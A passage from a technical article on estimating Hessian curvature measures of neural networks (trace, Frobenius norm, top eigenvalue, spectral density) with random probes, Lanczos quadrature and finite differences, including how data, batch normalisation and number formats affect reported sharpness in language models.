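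Rademacher probes can estimate the trace with less variance than Gaussian probes. Their entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance, so vᵢ² is always 1 and the diagonal adds no error. The variance is then twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), a Rademacher probe gives either 4 or 8, with a variance of 4, while a Gaussian probe has a variance of 40. Epperly and colleagues advise against Gaussian probes for trace estimation because they have a larger variance than Rademacher probes or random vectors of fixed length. The choice may matter little for a large network. If each steep direction involves a great many weights, the diagonal entries account for only a tiny part of the squared Frobenius norm, so removing their contribution hardly changes the variance.

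The same probes can be used to estimate the error. The s values of v·Hv are independent, so their sample variance divided by s estimates the variance of their average.

### The Frobenius norm from the same products

The vector Hv contains more information than its dot product with v. Its squared length is v·H²v, which is what the Hutchinson estimator would use for the matrix H². The trace of H² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so

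‖H‖_F² ≈ (1/s) Σₖ ‖Hvₖ‖².

Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, compute the Frobenius norm this way, with Gaussian probes and a square root at the end. Anyone who already has the products for the trace gets this estimate for the price of one extra dot product per probe. (The square root makes the estimate of the norm slightly too low on average, although the estimate of its square is unbiased.)

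By the same argument as before, the estimate of the squared Frobenius norm from one Gaussian probe has variance 2Σλᵢ⁴. The fourth powers give the largest eigenvalues even more influence. In the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10, the standard deviation of one probe is 45% of the squared norm, or about 22% of the norm itself. Averaging ten probes reduces the error in the norm to about 7%, and reducing it to 1% takes around 500 probes.

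A rough estimate needs far fewer probes. Epperly and colleagues calculate that the estimate lies within a factor of ten of the true norm with probability at least 92% for one Gaussian probe, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. These bounds hold for every matrix, whatever its size. The risk of a severe underestimate is greatest when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, because the probe may be almost perpendicular to its eigenvector.

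### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) combines the random probes with Lanczos iteration to estimate the density of the whole spectrum. Quadrature approximates an integral or a long sum by a weighted sum over a few points, called nodes.

Write the unit starting vector of a Lanczos run as q₁ = Σcᵢuᵢ, where the uᵢ are the unit eigenvectors of H. For any function f, let f(H) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors and with eigenvalues f(λᵢ). Then

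q₁·f(H)q₁ = Σᵢ cᵢ²f(λᵢ).

The squares cᵢ² add to 1. If q₁ points in a uniformly random direction, each square averages 1/n, so n times this expression is an unbiased estimate of Σf(λᵢ). This sum is the trace when f(x) = x and the squared Frobenius norm when f(x) = x².

The right-hand side has n terms, all unknown. Lanczos iteration replaces them with m known ones:

q₁·f(H)q₁ ≈ Σⱼ ωⱼf(θⱼ).

The nodes θⱼ are the Ritz values, and the weight ωⱼ is the square of the first component of the j-th unit eigenvector of T. Only the first component matters because q₁ is the first vector of the Lanczos basis, so its coordinates in that basis are e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). The ωⱼ are therefore the squared coefficients of e₁ in the eigenbasis of T, just as the cᵢ² are the squared coefficients of q₁ in the eigenbasis of H.

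With m steps the replacement is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. The vectors q₁, Hq₁, …, Hᵐ⁻¹q₁ all lie in the Krylov space, and there H acts like T, so Hᵏq₁ = QTᵏe₁ for k up to m − 1. For the highest power, put half of the factors on each side of the dot product and keep one H in the middle:

q₁·H²ᵐ⁻¹q₁ = (Hᵐ⁻¹q₁)·H(Hᵐ⁻¹q₁) = (Tᵐ⁻¹e₁)·QᵀHQ(Tᵐ⁻¹e₁) = e₁·T²ᵐ⁻¹e₁.

The last expression is Σωⱼθⱼ²ᵐ⁻¹. Lower powers split in the same way, and a polynomial is a sum of powers.

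In the example with H = diag(10, 1, 0) and starting vector (1, 1, 1)/√3, two Lanczos steps gave the Ritz values 9.95 and 0.45. Their weights are 0.339 and 0.661. The true spectrum has a third of its eigenvalues at 10 and two thirds at 0 and 1, so the weights are close to the right shares. Using unrounded values,

- trace: 3 × (0.339 × 9.95 + 0.661 × 0.45) = 11
- squared Frobenius norm: 3 × (0.339 × 9.95² + 0.661 × 0.45²) = 101.

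Both are exact. The sum of the cubes, 1,001, is also exact, because two steps give exact results up to degree 3. The sum of the fourth powers comes out at about 9,956 instead of 10,001.

The answers are exact because of the starting vector as well as the quadrature. The vector (1, 1, 1)/√3 has the same component along all three eigenvectors, so each cᵢ² equals its average of 1/3. Starting from (0.8, 0.6, 0) instead would give estimates of 20.3 for the trace and 193 for the squared Frobenius norm. For a general matrix and a random probe, the estimates are right only on average.

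More Lanczos steps would not fix this. The trace estimate is nα₁ and the estimate of the squared Frobenius norm is n(α₁² + β₁²), where α₁ and β₁ are the first entries of T and are available after one Hessian-vector product. To improve these two estimates, it is better to use further products on new probes than on a longer run from the same probe. Long runs are useful for estimating λ_max and the shape of the spectrum.

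Ghorbani and colleagues estimate that shape by choosing f to be a narrow Gaussian bump centred on a value t, so that the average of f(λᵢ) measures how densely the eigenvalues lie around t. Varying t gives the whole density. The quadrature is not exact because the bump is not a polynomial, but the error shrinks exponentially with the number of Lanczos steps, though more slowly for a narrower bump. The same Lanczos runs can be used for every t, so evaluating the density at more values needs no further Hessian-vector products.

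### How accurate is the estimated density?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested SLQ on a network small enough that they could compute every Hessian eigenvalue. It had one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 weights, and they trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits. They smoothed the exact spectrum with a Gaussian of variance 10⁻⁵ and compared it with an estimate from ten probes and 90 Lanczos steps per probe. The L1 error, the area between the two curves, was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. For a given probe, the quadrature error had fallen to 10⁻¹⁴ by 80 steps, so nearly all of the error comes from having only ten probes.

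They also tested approximating the bump by a polynomial chosen without regard to the spectrum. This failed badly with the same number of products, and even a polynomial of degree 500 did not fit the bump well.

An area of 0.0012 is weaker evidence of accuracy for the outliers than for the bulk. A misplaced eigenvalue adds to the area twice, once where it is missing and once where it wrongly appears, so this area is equivalent to misplacing about ten of the 15,910 eigenvalues. A classifier with ten classes has only about ten outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the range above 0.4 separately and found that the estimate detected the outliers there.

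A Lanczos run can also locate an outlier without showing how many eigenvalues lie there. In the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10, one run produces a single Ritz value at 10, because a single starting vector cannot separate equal eigenvalues. The weight of that Ritz value, multiplied by n, estimates the number of eigenvalues at 10. The true number is ten, and the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

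The bulk is easier, and it becomes easier as networks grow. In the bound that Ghorbani and colleagues prove, the error due to randomness falls with the square root of the number of weights times the number of probes. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, prove a guarantee that needs no smoothing. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the eigenvalues would have to move to turn the estimated spectrum into the true one. To keep this below a fraction t of the width of the spectrum, with failure probability η, it suffices to use

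12/t + ½ steps and 4 ln(2n/η) / ((n + 2)t²) probes,

both rounded up. For a million weights, an error of 1% of the width and 99% confidence, this gives 1,201 steps from a single probe. The number of steps is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues also construct matrices for which at least 1/(8t) products are necessary.

Such a guarantee doesn't help much with the trace. In the example with a million small eigenvalues, the width is about 10, so 1% of it is 0.1, while the average eigenvalue is 0.0011. A density can therefore satisfy the bound and still give a trace that is wrong by a factor of 90. Hutchinson's error formula is much tighter.

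Chen and colleagues also give an error bound that can be computed from a run's output alone. For any threshold, the quadrature estimate of the share of the spectrum below it is off by at most the largest weight ωⱼ, excluding error from the random probe. This bound is large for the VGG-16 run where one Ritz value carried most of the 37% of the spectrum that appeared negative, so it guarantees little about the share of negative eigenvalues.

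### Summing only the largest eigenvalues

A common shortcut skips the probes. It computes the k largest eigenvalues, which Lanczos iteration finds quickly, and leaves out the rest:

Tr(H) ≈ Σ_{i≤k} λᵢ and ‖H‖_F² ≈ Σ_{i≤k} λᵢ².

Whether this works depends on which of the two numbers one wants. The spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001 gives:

| | Top ten eigenvalues | The other million | Share from the top ten |
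|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (trace) | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Sum of squares | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Frobenius norm | 31.62 alone | 31.64 with all included | 99.95% |

An eigenvalue of 0.001 is ten thousand times smaller than one of 10, but its square is a hundred million times smaller. The million small eigenvalues therefore contribute more than the large ones to the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), but almost nothing to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). We can estimate the Frobenius norm, but not the trace, from the few eigenvalues that are largest in magnitude.

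On this spectrum, ten Gaussian random probes estimate the trace to within 1.3% but the Frobenius norm only to within 7%. The top ten eigenvalues give a much better estimate of the Frobenius norm if the outliers are distinct enough for Lanczos to separate them. Bisla and colleagues instead took the trace from 100 computed eigenvalues and the Frobenius norm from probes.

In real networks, summing only the largest eigenvalues can miss a large part of the trace. Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero supplied almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues in a 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation, even though its Hessian had strong outlier eigenvalues.

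The shortcut fails for the Frobenius norm too when the outliers are too weak. If the ten large eigenvalues are 0.1 instead of 10, their squares add up to 0.1, against 1 for a bulk of a million eigenvalues of 0.001, and the top ten give only 30% of the norm. This is a risk for networks with batch normalisation, because their outliers are much weaker. A larger bulk also makes the shortcut less accurate. With a billion eigenvalues of 0.001, the bulk's squares add up to 1,000, as much as those of ten eigenvalues of 10, and the top ten give 71% of the norm.

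When the Frobenius norm is estimated from the k largest eigenvalues, k can be too small, for instance ten for a data set with a hundred classes. The eigenvalues also have to be the largest in absolute value. In the ResNet-18 that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on ImageNet, negative eigenvalues contributed a large part of the sum of squared eigenvalues, which a sum over only the top positive ones would miss.

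To check whether the omitted eigenvalues matter, one can estimate the squared Frobenius norm with a few dozen random probes and compare it with the sum of the squares of the top k eigenvalues. The omitted eigenvalues matter if the probe estimate is well above that sum and the difference is larger than the estimate's error bar.

Truncation causes the largest errors when a formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, as the Takeuchi criterion does, because the smallest eigenvalues then contribute most. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, point out that a truncated Lanczos approximation of the inverse assigns zero to every direction outside the Krylov space. They keep the connection between the explored and unexplored directions and estimate the average size of the missing part with further random probes. The bias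 of this estimate falls exponentially with the number of Lanczos steps per probe, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of probes. Their method assumes that all eigenvalues are positive.

### PyHessian and faster trace estimators

PyHessian, an open-source package by Yao and colleagues, is commonly used for these calculations. It estimates the top eigenvalues by power iteration, the trace by the Hutchinson estimator with Rademacher probes, and the eigenvalue density by SLQ. Their paper lists no estimator for the Frobenius norm, but the trace routine already computes every Hv that such an estimator would need.

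The package can also analyse one part of a network at a time. The trace is a sum of diagonal entries, so the trace for the whole network is the sum of the layers' traces. Yao and colleagues computed separate traces for the three stages of residual networks. In the 32-layer network, removing batch normalisation from the last stage raised the trace faster than removing it from either earlier stage. The top eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm do not split this way, because they also depend on the entries of H that link weights in different layers.

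When a few large eigenvalues make the plain trace estimate noisy, it helps to deal with them separately. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, do this in three stages, each with a third of the products:

1. Multiply H by a set of random vectors and construct perpendicular unit vectors that span the results. These form the columns of a matrix Q. One multiplication by H is enough to turn the vectors roughly towards the steepest directions.
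2. Compute the trace of H within that space, Tr(QᵀHQ), exactly.
3. Estimate the trace of what is left with the Hutchinson estimator, using probes with their components in the space removed.

The random error now comes only from the third stage. Suppose that H has no negative eigenvalues and that Q contains its top k eigenvectors. Each remaining eigenvalue is at most Tr(H)/k, so the Frobenius norm of the remainder is at most Tr(H)/√k. Using k probes for the remainder gives an error of order Tr(H)/k, so the number of products needed for a relative error ε grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In the version that Epperly and colleagues analyse, 507 products guarantee a root-mean-square error of 1% for any H without negative eigenvalues, while the general bound for the plain estimator requires 20,000.

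Few network Hessians are that difficult. For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10, the plain estimator needs 17 Gaussian probes to reach 1% error. Hutch++ would need at least 20 Hessian-vector products to find the directions of those ten eigenvalues and compute their share of the trace. One more probe could then reduce the error to about 0.13%, so Hutch++ is the better choice only if that precision is useful.

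Later methods make better use of each product. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) describes an adaptive version that divides the products between the stages to meet a chosen error, and Nyström++, which needs only one pass over a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. XTrace uses each random vector in turn as the probe and the others to build the space, then averages the results. In tests by Epperly and colleagues on matrices from quantum physics, such methods all did about as well as the plain estimator when the eigenvalues decayed slowly, and better only when the decay was faster.

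The relative-error guarantees for Hutch++ do not apply to a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, whose trace can be small because large positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. In the ImageNet network of Ghorbani and colleagues, they nearly cancel, so an error of 1% of the sum of their absolute values would be more than half the trace. The Frobenius norm does not have this problem because squared eigenvalues cannot cancel.

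### Cost, error and what each number ignores

Below, a "product" means one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. Lanczos iteration must compute its products in sequence because each depends on the last, while independent probes can run in parallel.

| Number | Cost | Error | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max, from the largest Ritz value | Usually a few dozen products in sequence | Too low, if anything; small when λ_max stands clear of the other eigenvalues | Every other eigenvalue, including others nearly as large |
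| Trace, from s probes | s products, often ten or so | Standard deviation √(2/s)·‖H‖_F with Gaussian probes | How the curvature is spread over directions; positive and negative eigenvalues cancel |
| Frobenius norm, from s probes | The same s products as the trace | Standard deviation √(2Σλᵢ⁴/s) for the squared norm with Gaussian probes | The signs of the eigenvalues, and most of the bulk when outliers are strong |
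| Frobenius norm, from the top k eigenvalues | Usually a few dozen products in sequence | Too low by the omitted squares | The signs of the eigenvalues, and everything beyond the top k |

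## How far can the computed numbers be trusted, and do the methods reach large language models?

The error formulas so far assume exact products with one fixed Hessian. But the Hessian depends on choices about the data and the network's settings, so two papers can correctly report very different values for the same weights.

### Full data or a subsample

To save time, many studies compute the products on a random sample of B examples instead of the whole training set. Write H_B for the Hessian of the average loss over such a sample. Averaged over all possible samples, H_B equals the full Hessian H, so the trace comes out right on average. The top eigenvalue does not. Let u be the top eigenvector of H. For every sample, u·H_Bu is at most λ_max(H_B), because no unit vector has more curvature than the top eigenvalue. Averaging both sides over the samples gives

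λ_max(H) ≤ average of λ_max(H_B).

Suppose two training examples have Hessians diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2). Each has a λ_max of 2, but their average, diag(1, 1), has a λ_max of 1. A small sample tends to overestimate λ_max because it has steep directions that average out in a larger sample. The Frobenius norm is also too high, at 2 for each example and 1.41 for the average. Multiplying the same probe v by the Hessians of two independent samples and taking the dot product of the results gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm.

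Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, model the difference between H_B and H as a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a band with a width proportional to 1/√B. If the top eigenvalue of H lies well outside this band, λ_max of H_B exceeds that of H by an amount proportional to 1/B. So if λ_max is 12 on 1,000 examples and 11 on 2,000, it should be about 10 on a very large data set. If the top eigenvalue of H lies inside the band, the measured value mostly reflects sampling noise. Granziol et al. report that the theory matched results for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100.

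The difference between batch and full-data curvature also depends on how a network was trained. On a quadratic with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps diverge once λ exceeds 2/η. When training uses the full data set, λ_max typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches, batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on larger gradients. In networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, it settled near 2/η at every batch size, while the full-data λ_max settled lower, and lowest for the smallest batches. Curvature measured on training batches can therefore look the same in networks whose full-data λ_max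 differs.

Yao and colleagues used all 50,000 training images to compute their spectra on CIFAR-10. For language models, a small part of the training data may be enough. Granziol and Juarev computed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on 1,000 documents and found no meaningful change when they used 30 times as much data. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens (word fragments). Both studies compared plotted spectra, where a shift of a few per cent in λ_max would be easy to miss.

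### Batch normalisation, weight decay and augmentation

Batch normalisation can change the result much more. It uses the mean and spread of the current batch in training mode, and fixed averages collected during training in evaluation mode. Granziol measured the same networks in both modes. Gadam is an optimiser that combines Adam with weight averaging, and SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

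| Network and data | Training method | Reported Frobenius norm, training mode | Reported Frobenius norm, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | SGD with weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | SGD without weight decay | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Gadam | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SGD | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
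| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Gadam | 1.55 × 10⁻³ | 0.012 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Switching to evaluation mode doubled one value and reduced another by a factor of more than 20,000. The order within each pair stayed the same, but the ratio between the two WideResNets' values grew from about 400 to 5 million.

Such differences arise partly because, in training mode, doubling the weights that feed a unit also doubles the unit's mean and spread, which cancels the change and leaves the loss flat in that direction. In evaluation mode the mean and spread stay fixed, so the same change alters the output. Training mode also makes the loss on each example depend on the rest of its batch, so the Hessian changes with the batch size. Granziol prefers evaluation mode because it describes the network that makes the predictions.

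The figures in the table are probably not plain Frobenius norms. In evaluation mode, λ_max differed between the two WideResNets by a factor of nearly 1,000. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with n rows lies between its largest absolute eigenvalue and √n times that eigenvalue, and √n is about 6,000 here. A ratio of 5 million between the two networks' norms would therefore require one network's eigenvalues to be nearly all equally large and the other's nearly all zero. Squared norms, perhaps divided by the number of weights, would fit better, because 1,000² is a million.

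Weight decay penalises large weights. If the measured loss includes its penalty, ½γ‖w‖², every eigenvalue of the Hessian rises by γ. For the earlier spectrum, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, setting γ = 0.0005 raises the trace from 1,100 to 1,600, but λ_max only from 10 to 10.0005 and the Frobenius norm from 31.64 to 31.66. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that weight decay also lowers the λ_max at which gradient descent becomes unstable, from 2/η to 2/η − γ, where λ_max is measured on the loss without the penalty.

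Data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, also changes the loss, which becomes an average over altered copies of each image. Keskar and colleagues report sharpness values of 469 with augmentation and 925 without, but these don't isolate the effect because they come from separately trained networks. The three-term recurrence in Lanczos assumes a single matrix, but if every Hessian-vector product uses new random crops, each step works with a slightly different one. Reusing the same crops for every product avoids this. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, causes the same problem.

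### Finite differences on sharded models

Large language models often do not fit on one processor, so training software splits their weights across many. Exact Hessian-vector products are difficult to compute in this setting. Kalra and colleagues point out that fast routines such as Flash Attention usually do not implement second derivatives, and that simple ways of computing the products have to gather all the weights in one place.

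Granziol and Juarev therefore use finite differences, which need only the ordinary gradients at w + εv and w − εv. Each processor shifts only its own shard of the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights on eight processors, one Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer, an earlier system.

In exact arithmetic, this gives the average of Hv along the line from w − εv to w + εv. Its error has two parts:

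error ≲ (ε²/6)·A + (δ/ε)·‖g‖.

Here A measures how quickly the curvature changes along v, using fourth derivatives of the loss, δ is the relative rounding error of the number format, and g is the gradient. If the step ε is too large, it reaches regions with different curvature. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding noise. The best step is of order (δ‖g‖/A)^(1/3). For fp32, a 32-bit format, they estimate a best step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² and a typical error of 10⁻⁵. For bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, they estimate a best step of 0.1 and a typical error of 10⁻².

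In tests on Pythia-160M, the spectrum showed clear outliers only for step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², it looked like that of a random matrix. The step sizes that worked were about a tenth of the estimate for fp32. This would make sense if A were about a thousand times ‖g‖, since the best step size depends on the cube root of ‖g‖/A. Trying several step sizes is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

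The formula also omits the rounding of the weights themselves. Because v has length 1, a step ε changes a typical weight by about ε/√n. In Pythia-160M, a step of 10⁻⁵ changes each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size would not change. This may partly explain why the outliers disappeared.

Rounding becomes a bigger problem in larger models. Granziol and Juarev estimated a spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, using ε = 10⁻⁴. That changes a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than in the Pythia run that showed no visible outliers. They used ten Lanczos steps without re-orthogonalisation, on 64-token passages from WikiText. They found very large negative eigenvalues and take these as a sign that the model has not memorised the text, but they call the plot only indicative. The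 run shows that the computation is possible at this scale, but the eigenvalues may largely reflect rounding.

They compared fp32 with bf16 only for storing the Lanczos vectors. The spectra were nearly the same, with slightly broader outliers in bf16 at ε ≈ 10⁻³. The test does not show that the weights can also be stored in bf16, where a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 10⁻⁴. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored the vectors in fp16, but saw no difference between 32 and 64 bits. They were estimating eigenvalues up to a million times smaller than λ_max, which probably requires more precision than finding outliers.

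### Is the Hessian block-diagonal?

Many practical methods treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer and zeros everywhere else. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption with random probe vectors v. For each layer, they computed that layer's part of Hv, then set v to zero outside the layer and computed the same part again. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would match.

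In the 28 layers of Qwen-0.6B, the difference between the result from a block-diagonal approximation of the Hessian and the true result was on average 94% as long as the true result. The cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.31. If the layers are equally large, these numbers imply that each off-diagonal block has a little over half the Frobenius norm of a diagonal block. Because there are 27 off-diagonal blocks for each diagonal block, together they contribute most of the Hessian's Frobenius norm. A block-diagonal approximation would therefore give the exact trace but only about a third of the Frobenius norm.

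In a 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity 0.004. Granziol and Juarev take this as evidence of strong coupling between layers, but the numbers look more like noise. With a random probe, a layer's own block and the other blocks should make nearly perpendicular contributions. The error should then stay below 1, and the cosine should equal the length of the block's own contribution divided by that of the full result. An error of 1.21 would put this ratio at about 0.7, far from the measured cosine of 0.004. Independent noise in the two products would explain both numbers. The Qwen result is consistent with accurate products, so it is better evidence against the block-diagonal approximation.

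### How long does the quadratic picture hold?

Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-weight language models on 3 billion tokens of web text. Each of their 1,200-step Lanczos runs started from a single random probe and used 10 million tokens per product. Computing one spectrum therefore took 12 billion tokens, four times as many as training. For a fixed number of products, they found that adding steps helped more than adding probes, because each Ritz value in the tail averages over many eigenvalues. For the trace alone, more probes are better, as the previous section showed. The Hessian was harder to resolve than the Gauss-Newton matrix because Lanczos also has to find the negative end of its spectrum. They estimate that this halves the effective number of steps, which by the λ_max/m² rule makes the smallest resolvable eigenvalue four times as large.

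They also tested whether a quadratic approximation of the loss can predict training. At every tenth of the run, they replaced the loss with its quadratic expansion around the current weights, trained on that for another 10% of the token budget, and evaluated the resulting weights on the real network. The table shows how long the predicted fall in the loss stayed within 10% of the actual fall, as a share of the token budget, so the maximum is 10%.

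| Batch size | Start at 10% of training | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 5.8% |

The quadratic expansion of the loss predicts almost nothing in the first half of training but works well near the end, when studies of generalisation usually measure sharpness. This result comes from runs with a gradually falling learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the expansions tracked the real loss very poorly. The quadratic also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian, to rule out directions in which the predicted loss would fall without limit. The test therefore supports a quadratic description of late training, but it doesn't show that λ_max, the trace or the Frobenius norm of H predicts generalisation.

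The spectra also show why "largest eigenvalue" can be ambiguous. The optimiser Adam gives each weight its own step size, so its stability depends on a preconditioned Hessian, H rescaled by those step sizes. At batch size 64, the negative eigenvalues of this matrix were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and at batch size 1,024 they were much larger. Power iteration would then find a negative eigenvalue instead of λ_max.

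In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the spectrum of LLaMA-3-1B during training with weights rounded to a few bits. They counted estimated eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. After 80,000 training steps, these made up 41% of the spectrum with 3-bit weights, 55% with 2-bit weights and 63% with 1-bit weights. The largest eigenvalues shrank in the same order, from about 6 to 2 to less than 1. If all eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, more of them fall below a fixed cutoff, so the growing share of zeros may only reflect the smaller scale of the spectrum. A cutoff relative to λ_max would separate this change in scale from a change in the spectrum's shape.

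### A cheaper substitute for λ_max

Kalra and colleagues avoid Hessian-vector products. They take the update that the optimiser is about to make, look for the smallest learning rate η_c at which it would raise the loss, and define critical sharpness as λ_c = 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until two values bracket η_c, then narrows the interval by bisection. It usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no gradients beyond the one used to compute the update.

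If the loss is quadratic and the update follows the gradient g, then

λ_c = g·Hg / ‖g‖².

This is an average of the eigenvalues of H, weighted by the squared components of g along the eigenvectors. It equals the first Lanczos coefficient, α₁, for a run that starts from g. It never exceeds λ_max, and equals λ_max only if g is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. For H = diag(10, 1, 0) and g = (1, 1, 1), λ_c is 3.67, while λ_max is 10.

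In small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the full data set, λ_c stayed almost constant early in training while λ_max rose, and then λ_c jumped to 2/η. Kalra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which η_c reached 40/λ_max, so λ_c was a twentieth of λ_max. With Adam, λ_c approximates the curvature of the preconditioned Hessian. λ_c is therefore useful for following the stability of a training run, but it is a poor replacement for λ_max for comparing networks trained in different ways.

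The method needs little enough compute to run on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Its λ_c fell quickly at the start of training, then rose through the rest as the learning rate decreased. Kalra and colleagues also computed an update from a mostly mathematical mixture of text and measured how far the model could move along it before its loss on different texts rose. The resulting sharpness was about ten times higher for general web text than for the other tasks. The choice of text can therefore affect a language model's measured sharpness as much as the choice of algorithm does.

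### What a paper must state

To make its sharpness values comparable with another paper's, a paper must state:

- The matrix: the full Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix or a preconditioned version, and whether it covers the whole network or separate layers. Meterez and colleagues, for example, build layer-specific learning-rate factors into theirs.
- The number: λ_max or the largest absolute eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm or its square, and any division by the number of weights.
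- The loss: which data, how many examples or tokens, the sequence length, any augmentation, and whether the loss includes the weight-decay term. All products should use the same examples.
- The network's state: batch normalisation and dropout in training or evaluation mode, the batch size if batch normalisation is in training mode, and whether the weights are averages over several training steps.
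- The point in training: the checkpoint, its training loss, the optimiser, the batch size and the current learning rate.
- The computation: the number of Lanczos steps and probes, re-orthogonalisation, the spread between probes, and the number format of the weights, gradients and stored vectors. For finite differences, it should also give ε and the result for at least one other value of ε.

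## Why use the Frobenius norm or the trace rather than the top eigenvalue?

The top eigenvalue λ_max describes the worst small step away from a minimum, and the trace describes the average one. A step of length ε raises the loss by at most ½λ_maxε², while random noise with variance σ² in every weight raises it by ½σ²Tr(H) on average. Both formulas follow from writing the rise in terms of the components d₁, …, d_n of a step d along the unit eigenvectors of the Hessian H:

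½ d·Hd = ½ Σλᵢdᵢ².

For a step of fixed length, the squares dᵢ² add up to ε², and the rise is largest when the whole step lies along the steepest eigenvector. For random noise, each dᵢ² averages σ². If the noise is Gaussian, the standard deviation of the rise is proportional to the Frobenius norm and equals σ²‖H‖_F/√2. The gradient after the step is Hd, and its squared length averages σ²‖H‖_F².

A step in the worst direction can raise the loss far more than an average step of the same length. If the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in the worst direction, but by only about 0.0000055 on average over random directions. If the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss, λ_max matters most when the shift lies along the direction of highest curvature, and the trace matters most when the shift is random.

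The average-case formula also works when training has not quite reached a minimum. The gradient g then adds a term g·d to the change in the loss for a step d, and this term averages to zero over random steps. It remains for the worst-case step, where it outweighs the curvature if the step is small. As Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, the worst-case rise then mostly measures the length of the gradient. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) tested the average-case formula by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of fine-tuned networks 100 times. The mean rise in the loss matched ½σ²Tr(H) to within 3%.

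### The trace in PAC-Bayes bounds

The average case also connects the trace to a proven upper limit on the test loss, called a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The bound applies to a network with random weights and uses two distributions over those weights, a prior P chosen without looking at the training data and a distribution Q centred on the trained weights. With high probability, the average test loss under Q is at most slightly more than the average training loss under Q, plus a penalty proportional to KL(Q‖P)/N. N is the number of training examples, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how much Q differs from P.

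Zhang, Li and Ju apply this to fine-tuning. Their P is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights w₀, and Q is a Gaussian centred on the fine-tuned weights w, both with variance σ² in every weight. Two terms then depend on σ:

- The noise raises the training loss by ½σ²Tr(H).
- The divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. The noise also raises the test loss, which offsets part of the first term, but the trade-off remains. The best σ² makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then proportional to the square root of the trace times the squared distance, divided by N. The final bound is

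test loss ≤ (1 + a)·[training loss + √(Cαr²/N)] + smaller terms,

where a is a small positive number, C is the largest possible loss, r is the radius of the region of weights under consideration, and α is an upper limit on the trace.

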